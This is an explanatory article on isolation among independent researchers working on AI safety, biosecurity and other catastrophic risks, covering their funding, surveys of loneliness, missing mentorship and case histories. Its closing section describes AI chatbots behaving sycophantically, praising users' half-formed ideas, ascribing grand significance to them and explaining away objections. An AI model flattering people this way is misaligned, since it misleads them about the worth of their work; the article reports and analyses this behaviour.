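# Isolation among independent researchers on existential and catastrophic risk

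## Who works independently on existential and catastrophic risk

Independent researchers on existential and catastrophic risk study threats to humanity as a whole, without an employer or university directing their work. They usually support themselves with a personal grant, savings or another job. Many say that they work alone, get little feedback and struggle to explain what they do to people outside a small community. Most of the published evidence about them comes from AI safety, the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much less comes from biosecurity, nuclear policy or the general study of catastrophes.

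An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Permanently losing control of AI systems more capable than people would be an existential catastrophe even if most of humanity survived. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. A nuclear war whose smoke blocked the sun and ruined several years of harvests might starve billions of people but leave survivors able to rebuild. An engineered virus could pose either kind of risk, depending on how many people it killed. The phrase "long-term risks" covers both.

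### A field that grew up outside universities

Universities were slow to take up the subject. The oldest organisation listed in Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and Cambridge has had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, dates from 2014. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed people worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe".

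So those people built their own arrangements. They post and argue over much of their research on LessWrong, on its more selective offshoot the Alignment Forum, and on the EA Forum, three linked websites where a piece can appear on the day its author finishes it. Their money comes largely from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The best known of these funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. By Transformer's account it put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" from January 2024 onwards. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.)

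Universities have since become more receptive to AI safety, and many students now enter the field. But the older arrangements remain, and they make independent work possible by letting people without a position publish on forums and apply directly to donors. Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. Someone doing the same research in another city can read nearly everything these people publish without meeting any of them.

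### Routes into independent work

The EA Forum's *Independent research* page defines independent research broadly, as research done outside an organisation, with or without funding, including by people who do it separately from a job. Two or more people working together outside any institution arguably count as well. In practice, the line between an independent researcher and an organisation is unclear. Transformer calls Alex Altair an independent researcher, but Altair leads a team, Dovetail, which McAleese lists as an organisation with five staff.

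Two guides from the early 2020s give a fair idea of what the role involved then. One is John Wentworth's enthusiastic *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems act as their designers intend. Wentworth was 29, expected to earn about $90,000 that year and chose every research question alone. He used "independent" to mean both being self-employed and having no standard agenda to follow. Self-employed people who worked under a mentor were independent only in the first sense.

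Wentworth argued for working this way because alignment researchers had no shared account of what the main problems were or which tools suited them. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had described the study of light before Newton in much the same terms. When nobody knows the right approach, a person with no loyalty to an existing one may be more useful working alone than joining somebody else's project. However, researchers whose starting assumptions differ from everybody else's have to write them out, with the intuitions behind them, before anyone can give useful comments or a grant. Wentworth thought that this writing would bring social connections in time, though slowly for people outside the Bay Area.

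Marius Hobbhahn was warier in *Some advice on independent research* (2022). Hobbhahn had spent about a year doing AI safety research alongside a doctorate, was about to take six months off to do it full-time, and later became chief executive of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The advice starts from an apparent paradox. Independent work requires people to set an agenda, keep to it and notice their own mistakes. Institutions would like to hire people who can do all that, and people who can't will probably produce weak research alone, so by this reasoning hardly anyone should be independent.

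Hobbhahn thought the paradox was only apparent, because people come to independent work by several routes and want different things from it. Some are between jobs and use a few months to learn new skills or produce something to show employers. Students with research training may take on a safety project alongside a master's degree or a doctorate on another subject, and Hobbhahn considered them the most obvious candidates for a short period of independent work. Others have an agenda that no existing group has taken up. Hobbhahn gave Wentworth as an example, and advised such people to start mentoring others before long, since an idea good enough to win funding is probably worth more than one researcher's time.

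Others choose to work independently because they want complete freedom over their research, want part-time hours because of family, or want to live in a particular place. One reader told Hobbhahn they had worked independently because they did not want to change cities and few organisations would hire remotely. Some people can't get a job because there are more capable applicants than posts. In 2022, Hobbhahn hoped the shortage of posts would pass, and worried that independent research was becoming the standard response to it.

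How people come to work independently affects their isolation. A doctoral student with a side project still has a department and a supervisor, even if neither knows much about AI safety. Someone whose research agenda no group shares may have chosen to work alone and be good at it. Someone who wanted a job but got a six-month grant instead spends as much time alone without having chosen to.

Hobbhahn also sketched a typical grant period, guessing from many conversations, without data. A researcher wins funding for a plausible plan, makes early progress and meets an obstacle. They cut the project down, find it still too ambitious, and narrow it to one sub-question. The money runs out with the work half done. They publish what they have, get a few kind responses, and move on dissatisfied. Both guides come from people for whom independence went well, so neither can show how often it does.

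### How independent researchers pay for their time

The Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donors' money that a few part-time managers gave away, was the best-known source of personal grants for most of the field's recent history. Wentworth spent about a day on each application and usually heard back within a month. Applicants needed a proposal that showed a real grasp of the problem, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or good writing already online. Wentworth expected most newcomers to depend on their online writing.

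The grants were modest and short. The fund made more than 820 of them between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in all, according to Lowe Lundin (2026) in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average, which includes grants to organisations, was a little over $40,000. Peter Hartree received one of the larger personal grants, $60,000 for independent study and a few special projects, according to EA Funds' *December 2021* grant report.

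A second source is Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which is open to individuals in any country and covers biosecurity as well as AI. It also pays for degrees, but its examples of self-directed study, career exploration and sabbaticals last three months to a year. A physicist might spend six months learning machine learning, or a computational biologist four months learning about DNA synthesis screening (checking custom DNA orders for dangerous sequences). One past recipient, Bryce Cai, had funding for three to six months of study, dropped the plan when a biosecurity organisation offered an internship, and now works there full-time. Coefficient Giving describes such grants as help towards a career, so they suit people who are independent temporarily better than people who plan to stay independent.

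Grants rarely cover the start of an independent researcher's work. Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received a first grant in late 2019, after trying different things. Wentworth guessed that someone who knew from the start what they wanted could get a grant within a few months, but even then they would have to live on savings or do the research in the evenings after other work. Some people combine sources of support. Robi Rahman, another of Coefficient Giving's recipients, spent four months on part-time self-study and internships while finishing a master's degree.

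The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh (2026), who led the fund, explained that its managers had other work they thought more valuable and that many more funders were active in AI safety than in 2017. Parikh also wrote that grants to individuals, including independent researchers, were among those that created the most legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Over time, this had narrowed the range of grants Parikh was willing to consider.

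Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, still accepts individuals and takes applications all year. Its grants typically fall between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. It began with about $1 million and aims to raise much more. Lundin, who runs it, argues that the field has plenty of courses, fellowships and study grants for individuals but too few organisations, so the fund mainly aims to help founders. A researcher who wants another year alone with a problem can apply but is not the fund's priority. For now, the fund does not support work on biosecurity or nuclear risk unless it also involves AI.

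Most of the old fund's remaining money, up to about $2.8 million, was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through a new platform where several donors share applications and split the cost of grants. Oliver Habryka (2026) announced the platform in *Lightcone Commons*. He expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million, with recommendations due around October 23, 2026, and another round every three months. Individuals can apply from almost anywhere, although Habryka warned that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. Smaller grants come through Manifund, a website where chosen experts give away other people's money. Its *Where regrantors give* page records 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each.

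There is probably more money for AI safety in 2026 than in any earlier year, but an independent researcher's share of it depends on funds that are only months old. Outside AI, independent researchers have fewer funders to choose from. In January 2026 a group of nuclear funders gave $5.44 million to 12 projects after an open call that drew nearly 500 applications, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). All 12 awards went to organisations, although individual researchers had also applied.

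### How many people there are

McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time, or the equivalent, at AI safety organisations in 2025. Roughly 600 did technical research, and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's total for 2022 was 400. To make the estimates, McAleese looked for organisations using an AI search tool, visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety.

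Readers found both overcounts and undercounts in McAleese's estimate. One worked at a Cambridge centre that McAleese had counted as 25 people, and thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another pointed out that many academics do safety research without calling it that or belonging to a safety organisation, and expected the undercount to be the larger problem. McAleese largely agreed that the number measures employment at safety organisations. Looser estimates of everyone focused on the gravest risks from AI run to a few thousand.

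No census counts independent researchers, in AI safety or across long-term risks generally. Staff counts leave out most people who have no employer. McAleese's list includes a handful of one-person entries, but generally not people living on six-month grants. The careers charity 80,000 Hours runs what it calls a census, *Fill out this census of everyone interested in reducing catastrophic AI risks*, but its purpose is to pass names to recruiters, and many respondents only hope to enter the field. The Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants suggest that hundreds of independent researchers have had funding over the years, though some people received several grants and some grants went to organisations. There is no comparable figure for people who live on savings or work in their spare time. Without a total, a survey can show what share of its respondents is isolated, but not what share of all independent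 researchers is.

### Three kinds of isolation

"Isolation" has at least three meanings. Professional isolation is a lack of colleagues, mentors and regular feedback on one's work. Personal isolation is loneliness, or having nobody close who understands the work. Insularity is a community's limited exchange with outsiders, which can occur even when its members are not lonely.

Imagine a biologist in Lisbon who studies DNA synthesis screening on a four-month grant. Her husband trained in the same subject and they talk about it most evenings, and she regularly consults public health officials, but no one checks her methods. Her isolation is only professional. Suppose she moves to a shared office in London, where colleagues from several fields read her drafts every week, while her husband and friends stay in Portugal. Her isolation is now personal instead. If her husband joins her, and the office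 later fills with people who read the same forum and have stopped talking to anyone in public health, she has good feedback and good company, but her community is insular.

The conditions can also reinforce one another. Altair told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. This habit saves time for people inside the network, but it makes a first colleague harder to find for an applicant who knows nobody there.

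## How many report isolation, and what they mean by it

Spencer Greenberg and Yanni Kyriacos each surveyed people who work, or hope to work, on long-term risks or related causes, and asked about loneliness. About a third of Greenberg's respondents reported it, compared with nearly three-quarters of Kyriacos's, though much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Neither published separate figures for independent researchers, so the rate among them is unknown. The surveys are more useful for comparing loneliness with other complaints and for seeing who lacks mentors and feedback.

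### Two small surveys

Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, described his survey in a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. His team asked people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes popular in effective altruism about the psychological challenges of their work. Each question got between 60 and 110 answers, because some questions were optional and some people gave up partway. Respondents were mostly between 25 and 45 and had typically spent less than ten years in their field. An EA Forum post that summarised the results in August 2026 gave the sample size as 80.

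Respondents chose from a list of challenges, and the median respondent chose six. Loneliness or isolation came well down the list, at 32%. By comparison, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 60% had impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for one's position), 59% had some experience of burnout and 56% felt guilt. Relationship difficulties connected with work came to 28%. When Greenberg's team asked people to describe their challenges in their own words, only about 13% brought up loneliness or relationships. Greenberg's reading was that these are fairly common problems but not usually anyone's biggest.​

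The 13% is worth reporting alongside the 32%, because a list reminds people of problems they would not have thought to write down. But some people may find it easier to tick a box than to write about being lonely.

Greenberg also reported that 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of psychological challenges, and that 52% thought these challenges harmed their productivity at least moderately. Both figures cover every challenge on the list, so they don't show that isolation makes people leave. Very few respondents appeared to have clinical anxiety or depression. A couple pointed out that the survey gave them no way to say that the work had improved their mental health.

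*2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected* (2024) reports a survey by Kyriacos, who organises the AI safety community in Australia and New Zealand and wanted to know what was holding people there back. Kyriacos first held 35 interviews of about an hour each, used them to identify 15 barriers to a career and two common signs of poor mental health, and then wrote a survey question about each. Of the 37 people who responded, 17 already worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to.

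The survey question was how often respondents had felt "lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI Safety career". Of the 36 who answered, 2 chose "always", 12 "often", 12 "sometimes", 7 "rarely" and 3 "never". The two-thirds in the title leaves out those who chose "always", and including them makes it 26 of 36, or 72%. But plenty of people in any career would say they sometimes feel disconnected. Only 14 of the 36, or 39%, chose "often" or "always". That is close to Greenberg's 32%, and the difference means very little with samples this small.

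Kyriacos also asked how much each barrier had held people back, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). These are the average scores for the barriers closest to professional isolation, with jobs for comparison:

| Barrier | Everyone | Technical | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few well-paid local jobs | 3.11 | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| Lack of mentors | 3.03 | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| Weak local networks | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.54 |
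| Lack of good feedback | 2.08 | 2.50 | 1.23 |
| Lack of collaborators | 2.06 | 2.10 | 1.69 |

The 21 people in or aiming for technical work rated the lack of a mentor as the worst barrier. They also scored the lack of feedback about twice as high as the 13 governance people did, the largest difference between the two groups on any question. Kyriacos offers no explanation. Perhaps governance people can get useful comments from colleagues in ordinary policy jobs, or fewer of them had yet produced anything to comment on.

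Seven of the 20 technical people who answered felt lonely or disconnected often or always, compared with 5 of the 13 governance people. If missing feedback were the main reason people felt lonely, the share should have been noticeably higher among the technical people. These numbers are too small to rule out a link between missing feedback and loneliness, but they fit the idea that professional and personal isolation are different problems.

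### Why neither survey gives a rate for independents

Both surveys relied on volunteers. People who are struggling may be more eager to answer questions about psychological challenges, which would inflate the figures. But people who left the field because they were lonely are less likely to answer, so the surveys would undercount them. Kyriacos, who had no training in social science or statistics and only a few hours to write up the results, warned readers to expect errors.

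The bigger obstacle is that both samples mix people in very different situations. Greenberg gave no breakdown by employment or by cause, so readers can't separate grant-holders from salaried employees in his figures, or people in biosecurity from people in animal welfare. Kyriacos asked whether people currently worked in an AI safety role, but someone on a six-month personal grant could reasonably have answered yes or no.

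The same overall loneliness rate could result from very different rates among independent researchers. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 10 of 80 respondents were independent and that 26 of the 80 were lonely, which is about Greenberg's 32%. Those 26 could include 8 of the 10 independent researchers (80%) or only 2 of them (20%).

Other research in progress has similar limits. The questionnaire in *Survey: psychological impact of long-term AI engagement* is open to AI developers, policy researchers, safety advocates and anyone worried about the technology. In *Seeking participants for study of AI safety researchers*, a doctoral student in organisational psychology at Boston College recruits current and former AI safety researchers for interviews about how people stay motivated despite obstacles such as a lack of feedback. The interviews could reveal a good deal about how isolation develops,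 but they won't show how common it is because the participants are volunteers.

Doctoral students are an obvious comparison group, since they also spend long periods on problems that few people around them understand. Zsolt Kelly-Bene, commenting on the EA Forum, compared Greenberg's results with figures for early-career academics that an AI model had found. In one study of 222 doctoral researchers in and around Berlin, 24% were severely or very severely lonely. That is lower than Greenberg's 32%, but may not mean the doctoral researchers were less lonely, because severe loneliness is a stricter test than ticking "loneliness or isolation" on a list. The Berlin researchers also answered during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were lonelier than usual.

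Kelly-Bene's comparison did not include freelancers, who would be a closer match for independent researchers because they also often work without colleagues and have to keep finding their next source of income.

### Explaining the work to other people

People who describe this kind of loneliness mostly talk about conversations that go wrong. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, had also spoken to a couple of therapists whose patients mostly work on existential risk. The therapists told her that their patients feel cut off because friends, relatives and strangers think they are alarmists or suspect they have joined a cult.

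In 2026 a coach who works with people in AI safety described a related problem on the EA Forum. Clients kept saying that they couldn't talk to anyone outside the field about how the work felt, because their friends didn't have the background. It hardly mattered whether the friends agreed with them. When clients tried to talk about feeling anxious, they ended up spending 20 minutes explaining alignment and how soon powerful AI might arrive, or the friend ended the conversation almost at once by saying that somebody surely had it under control.

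The coach saw the same difficulty in therapy. A client can usually give a therapist the necessary background in a few minutes. But someone frightened by a new AI system may spend most of the session explaining why more computing power matters, what an AI agent is and why a particular kind of failure seems plausible.

The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov, who treats people working on AI safety, describes a woman he calls Bella in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (2023). She was frightened that nobody knew how to align advanced AI. Her therapist treated the fear as irrational, which made her more anxious and left her feeling that even her therapist did not understand her.

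Greenberg's account of cognitive behavioural therapy suggests why this happens. A therapist may ask a patient to weigh the evidence for and against a worrying thought. This often helps when the worry is that a friend who hasn't texted back has stopped liking them. But someone who works on existential risk has probably already studied the evidence at length and still thinks the danger is real.

Some therapists and coaches know the subject. One coach with ten years in effective altruism counted 80 providers in a directory meant for its members, yet had received only about a dozen enquiries outside conferences in nearly five years. The person who summarised Greenberg's survey had looked for a therapist in the existing directories and hadn't found them very helpful. So at least part of the problem may be matching clients to providers, and a shortage of providers may matter less than it seems.

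Many people also expect to be laughed at. The coach said that powerful people had publicly mocked or dismissed such worries. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Someone who has heard enough of this may not try at all.

A newcomer to AI safety, who was spending nearly all their free time studying it, described how friends reacted when they talked about it. A friend's expression would change from interest to disbelief, and then to worry about them. The newcomer began to change the subject or offer some harmless fact about AI that the friend could enjoy, and afterwards felt guilty for retreating. They attributed their loneliness to a feeling of living on a different timescale from their friends, not to disagreement. The friends were sensibly planning holidays and big family events, while the newcomer was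 thinking about a technology that might soon transform everything. They compared themselves to astronauts who come home changed by the sight of Earth from orbit and find everyone else the same as before, but they also wondered whether they had simply read too much by people who were already convinced.

People with jobs in the field can be isolated too. Another of Ivanov's cases, Chang, is a scientist at an AI lab who lives far from the main centres of AI safety and has nobody nearby to discuss it with. When he raised alignment at his aunt's birthday party, his relatives were a bit curious but didn't much care. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people can have the opposite problem. Greenberg, who lives in New York, was shocked on some visits to find that he couldn't have a single conversation that wasn't about AI, even at parties.

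People inside the community can also grow apart. The therapists told Rodriguez about patients who no longer felt close to some of their best friends because they disagreed about the risks. Two people may both fear a catastrophe from AI, but if one takes a safety job at a leading AI company, the other may think the job makes that catastrophe more likely.

Some people also can't share what is on their minds, or choose not to. At a 2024 effective altruism conference in London, a therapist said that some of her clients' work was confidential, and that others kept quiet to avoid frightening their families. This probably affects biosecurity more than most fields. A researcher who has worked out how someone might make a virus more dangerous has an information hazard (true information that could do harm if it spread), and may be unable to tell even a partner why they've had a bad week.

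One reader of Ivanov's post had felt alienated until they started a project and began working with others. They were pleasantly surprised by how receptive people outside technology were when AI risk came up naturally and in down-to-earth terms. Greenberg advises people to talk about how the work affects them rather than argue about the facts, because a friend who doubts the danger can still sympathise with someone who finds their job disturbing. Rodriguez wasn't sure this would work with everyone she knew, and guessed that some would just think she was "kind of insane".

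Greenberg's respondents give his advice some support. Of the remedies they had tried, they were especially likely to name therapy, medication and talking to friends and family as the most helpful. However, people with sympathetic friends are presumably more willing to try talking to them.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the researchers themselves. A project that was recruiting researchers in August 2026 plans to interview people in AI safety about their relationships and, where possible, their relatives, partners and old friends. That could correct some misunderstandings. For example, a mother who is upset that her son left university to work on AI safety may believe the risk is real but still think he should have finished his degree.

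### Is the subject to blame, or the job?

The summary of Greenberg's survey started an argument on the EA Forum about what causes the distress. Kelly-Bene questioned whether work on catastrophic risk is unusually hard on people. He thought people should distrust that explanation because it is flattering to believe that one is suffering because one's work is so important. Long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers could produce similar distress in any field. Early-career academics have similar complaints. In Nature's survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns, compared with 45% in Greenberg's survey who had considered leaving or cutting back.

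Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Academia is notorious for low pay and too many PhDs for too few secure jobs. The commenter argued that AI safety has more money and lacks those pressures, yet its people are about as anxious and lonely, so something else must be causing their distress. The obvious candidate, in the commenter's view, is the constant thought of catastrophe.

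Kelly-Bene replied that AI safety does not lack those pressures. Money is plentiful in the field as a whole, but many newcomers move between fellowships and grants that last only weeks or months, applying again each time. Postdoctoral researchers are insecure too, but their contracts usually run for years. Kelly-Bene did not conclude that fear of catastrophe adds little. His point was that similar rates of distress can't show that it adds much, when the working conditions are similar as well.​

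Kelly-Bene has the stronger case here, at least for independent researchers, whose income is about as insecure as any in the field. But the comparison can't show how much the subject itself matters, so it helps to look at people who face a frightening subject from a more secure position.

Climate scientists are the usual comparison group, and the coach who wrote about the 20-minute explanations drew on research about them. Some researchers describe their distress as pre-traumatic stress, which is distress about something that has not happened yet and can grow as the evidence accumulates. The term was first used mainly for soldiers awaiting deployment. In a 2021 survey of scientists who write the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports, 61% said they felt grief, anxiety or other distress. These scientists are mostly established in their careers, so insecure jobs are unlikely to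 explain all of their distress.

The comparison is limited because the 61% includes people who felt distress only infrequently, and the figure doesn't measure loneliness. The coach knew of no study of pre-traumatic stress in AI safety and admitted to reasoning by analogy. Climate scientists also have to explain less, because nearly everyone they meet has heard of climate change. They may instead be lonely because listeners agree that the issue is important but do very little about it. A reply under Ivanov's post described conversations about global warming this way and likened conversations about AI risk to them.

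Other explanations put less weight on the subject and the job. *EA is bad for mental health and I'm tired of pretending it's not* (2024) partly blames the community, arguing that the EA Forum and similar websites encourage extreme views. If so, independent researchers whose only contact with colleagues is online may be especially exposed to those views. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* attributes most burnout in the field to a lack of hope, with overwork a lesser cause. Greenberg's figures don't fit this very well, because only 29% of his respondents reported depression or hopelessness, while 59% reported burnout. At least half of those with burnout therefore did not report feeling hopeless.

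The job and the subject probably isolate researchers in different ways. Short grants and scarce posts can leave a researcher without colleagues or a mentor, and a historian living on six-month grants would have the same trouble. The subject can make conversations with friends and family difficult. Many doctoral students can't interest their families in their research, but they are rarely trying to tell them, as researchers on catastrophic risk often are, that everyone may be in danger.

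These problems need different remedies. Longer grants and steadier jobs would help with the first, and Kelly-Bene argued that such changes are easier to make while a field is young. But those changes would do little for someone like Bella, who needs a therapist or a group of peers already familiar with AI.

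## Doing research without a mentor or regular feedback

Much of a supervisor's help comes in short, timely remarks, such as that someone in Toronto is already doing the same work, or that a graph looks too good and should be checked for a bug. An independent researcher may learn these things months later or never. The technical people in Kyriacos's survey rated the lack of a mentor as their worst barrier.

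### Choosing a question

A new researcher at a university or company usually gets a first research question from someone who knows what other people are working on, including work that isn't public yet. Independent researchers have to work out what others are doing from papers, forum posts and conversations, and they can still waste their time even if they do this carefully.

In *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research*, Anaeli V. (2026) describes following common advice to find a project that needs doing and do it, instead of applying for jobs. Anaeli V. had a background in policy and a contract job that was about to end. They contacted researchers in AI governance and biosecurity, found a list of open questions, and picked one that involved both fields. They defined the scope, mapped the existing regulations and kept talking to experts. Then they learned that somebody at an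 organisation linked to effective altruism was already working on almost the same topic. None of the experts had known about this work, as they could each describe their own research but not the whole field.

Anaeli V. acknowledged that this might have been bad luck. Their separate attempt at global health research led to a good partnership with an organisation that knew how it would use the results. But lists of open questions go out of date, and newcomers tend to read the same ones, so several people may start on a question that somebody has already answered.

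Biosecurity researchers probably find it harder than most to work without a mentor or regular feedback. *Talking with a biosecurity professional (quick notes)* records one insider's view that much of the field's information is unpublished, and that newcomers have to learn it by talking to people. Some of it is too dangerous to publish. Someone working alone therefore can't rely on a search to find earlier work, and may not be able to safely post a draft to ask about it. In *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a community organiser who has launched several mentored research programmes asked biosecurity organisations to write at least short public articles on topics they would like somebody to study. The organiser considered a shortage of mentors the biggest constraint on any mentored programme.

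Independent researchers can also choose new questions that nobody needs answered. Daniel Eth, who evaluated applications as a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, thought the largest danger for long-term independent researchers was that their work would drift away from the field's actual concerns and end up with negligible value. Eth raised this in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, when recommending $80,401 for Tegan McCaslin, who had already received two grants for independent research on AI forecasting. McCaslin had compared bird brains with primate brains, and biological evolution with machine learning, for clues about how AI might develop. Eth thought she had avoided the danger so far because of her good judgement and sound understanding of the field.

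Eth also valued McCaslin's questions because hardly anyone else was studying them, and expected many academics to dismiss such work as too speculative. This makes drift hard for the researcher to notice, since a worthwhile question can look much like a pointless one when nobody else is working on either.

Asking an expert before starting helps less than it might. A reviewer of fellowship applications told Anaeli V. that when junior people ask for comments on an idea, they have usually spent less than half an hour on it and it is usually too vague to judge. The reviewer suggested first spending a couple of hours surveying the literature, writing a detailed plan and testing the riskiest part. This is sensible, but a supervisor would normally help with those steps.

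### Doing the work and showing it to someone

Eth's second warning was about weak feedback loops, both for individual projects and for the researcher's own skills. McCaslin had shown some unfinished work to senior researchers, and Eth advised her to share more of it, and more widely, for instance on the EA Forum. Eth also thought the main weakness of both her earlier projects was that they relied on very few data points, and that looking for more would have been worth the effort. Such a comment is most useful before the analysis begins, but Eth made it while assessing a third grant.

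Adam Gleave, a manager of the fund, set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He made an exception for Adam Shimi, who received $60,000 for a year of alignment research. Shimi had a doctorate and wanted to join an organisation eventually. He also had about an hour a week of informal mentoring from an established researcher, which many independent researchers lack. Gleave expected the mentoring to provide accountability and an independent view.

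People without colleagues can also wait too long to show their work. One founder spent about 18 months building a platform to automate AI safety research. The founder had two co-founders, one after the other, but often worked alone, with standards so high that little seemed ready to show. In February 2026 a friend finally tried the app and couldn't work out how to use it. The founder realized the product was much further from usable than they had thought, and soon gave up.

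In the same period the founder ran the system on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring, and nearly tripled its average score in a month. They later wished they had started on the benchmark six to ten months earlier. A score is a crude substitute for a colleague's feedback, but it let them see every day whether the work was improving. Much research on long-term risks has no such score, so a researcher may have no clear sign of when to publish or stop. This could help explain the half-finished projects in Hobbhahn's sketch of a typical grant.

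### Four years in Kagoshima

The fullest account of trying to do this work alone is *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), by a programmer who goes by rmoehn online. He spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, a city in southern Japan. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science with very good grades, but no research training beyond that.

He began in April 2016 as a research student at the local university, studying what happens when people interrupt a program that learns by trial and reward. He also spent a lot of time looking for a job or internship at an alignment organisation. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work and wrote software in the hope that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers, would hire him. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research non-profit. It didn't hire him, but he improved one of its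 programs.

He then did nine months of work between January 2019 and January 2020, paid for by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. He had set his rate at $5,000 a month, which also had to cover social insurance and savings for periods without income. He built another program, read the main series of posts on the Alignment Forum and wrote up 23 possible projects. He chose one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time, and ran experiments. His results weren't good enough to persuade Christiano to continue funding him. The Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Foundation Fund both rejected his applications.

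His post opens with a diagram of what independent alignment research requires. As rmoehn explained, the requirements form a loop. Funding gives the researcher time for study and research. Study builds knowledge, which leads to results, and travelling or living near other researchers builds relationships. Results and relationships persuade funders to pay for more time. Someone who is weak in one part of the loop therefore has trouble with the rest. He knew too little mathematics and machine learning to get results quickly, and he lived too far away to meet other researchers by chance. He did not want to move, for family reasons, and he missed the best conferences and summer schools.

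He tried to fix some of this himself by keeping a public calendar of alignment events, so that he wouldn't miss any more, and organising a remote writing group. The AI Safety Camp in Toronto accepted him for 2020 and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself while it ran.

When he did research, he always doubted whether his work was useful, whereas with software he could tell whether it worked. He thought more feedback would settle the doubt, but getting it would again take time and relationships. In March 2020 he went back to software.

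rmoehn later added notes to his post. Two weeks after publishing it, he decided that his biggest strategic mistake had been to chase results and jobs from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning machine learning. By December he thought that projects might have been fine after all if he had kept to one area and built on what he learned. In 2021 he added that staying in one area would also have let him keep building relationships with the researchers there. An experienced supervisor might have raised all this in his first year. But he also blamed ordinary failings such as dawdling, and insisted that people had treated him well. He wondered whether theoretical research suited him at all, so a mentor might have helped him either succeed or leave in 2017.

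### Progress that nobody has checked

Short grants make a lack of feedback more harmful. If a grant lasts six months and the next funder needs a month or two to decide, the researcher has to apply in about the fourth month, with results from the first three. If no colleague has looked at those results, the application relies on the researcher's own judgment that they are progress, and a mistake in them can carry over into the next grant's plan.

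Funding delays add to the strain. A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund admitted in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund had not stayed fast and reliable as applications multiplied. The founder of the automation platform, who was spending about $5,000 a month of their own savings, complained of six-month funding cycles with no contact in between. A large funder eventually turned down their $1 million budget, citing a lack of research experience. That may have been a good reason, but the founder learned little from it about the quality of the work.

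Frequent applications probably also affect what people choose to do. Several of rmoehn's early projects were in effect auditions for particular employers, which partly explains why he moved between areas and kept starting from scratch. Eth's advice to share unfinished work is also riskier to follow if public criticism might arrive a month before a renewal decision.

An evaluator can provide some of the missing feedback. Eth read one of McCaslin's reports in full, skimmed the draft of the other, and published a page of specific comments on her methods and working conditions. Few applicants can expect that much attention. Anaeli V. pointed out that people who have never had a grant often need earlier work to get into fellowships that offer mentoring, but that work is hard to produce without a mentor. The reviewer who replied thought the earlier work needn't be closely related and that most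 people still learned to do research at universities.

### When an AI model takes the colleague's place

An AI model can read repeated drafts at any hour and costs very little, so it is an obvious substitute for a colleague. The main danger is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The effect can build up over a long conversation. A researcher describes a half-formed idea, and the model restates it in better prose and adds that it could matter a great deal. The researcher then develops that version. Each new reply depends on a longer text in which both treat the idea as sound, and a memory feature can carry that assumption into later conversations. If the researcher brings in an outside objection, the model may help explain it away.

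*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, often while rephrasing and extending what the user had just said. They also sometimes dismissed contrary evidence. The conversations came from people who had developed delusions, so the rate among ordinary researchers is presumably much lower.

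A sensible researcher can be misled by a language model's agreement if she underestimates how often it agrees with wrong ideas. Suppose she gives her idea a 1% chance of being right, and thinks the model would agree with a correct idea 90% of the time and with a wrong one 30% of the time. Each agreement should then triple the odds that she is right. Five agreements would raise the odds from 1:99 to 243:99, or about 71%, if they were independent, which replies in one conversation are not. But if the model agrees 90% of the time whatever she proposes, its agreement is not evidence for her idea, and she should still give it a 1% chance.

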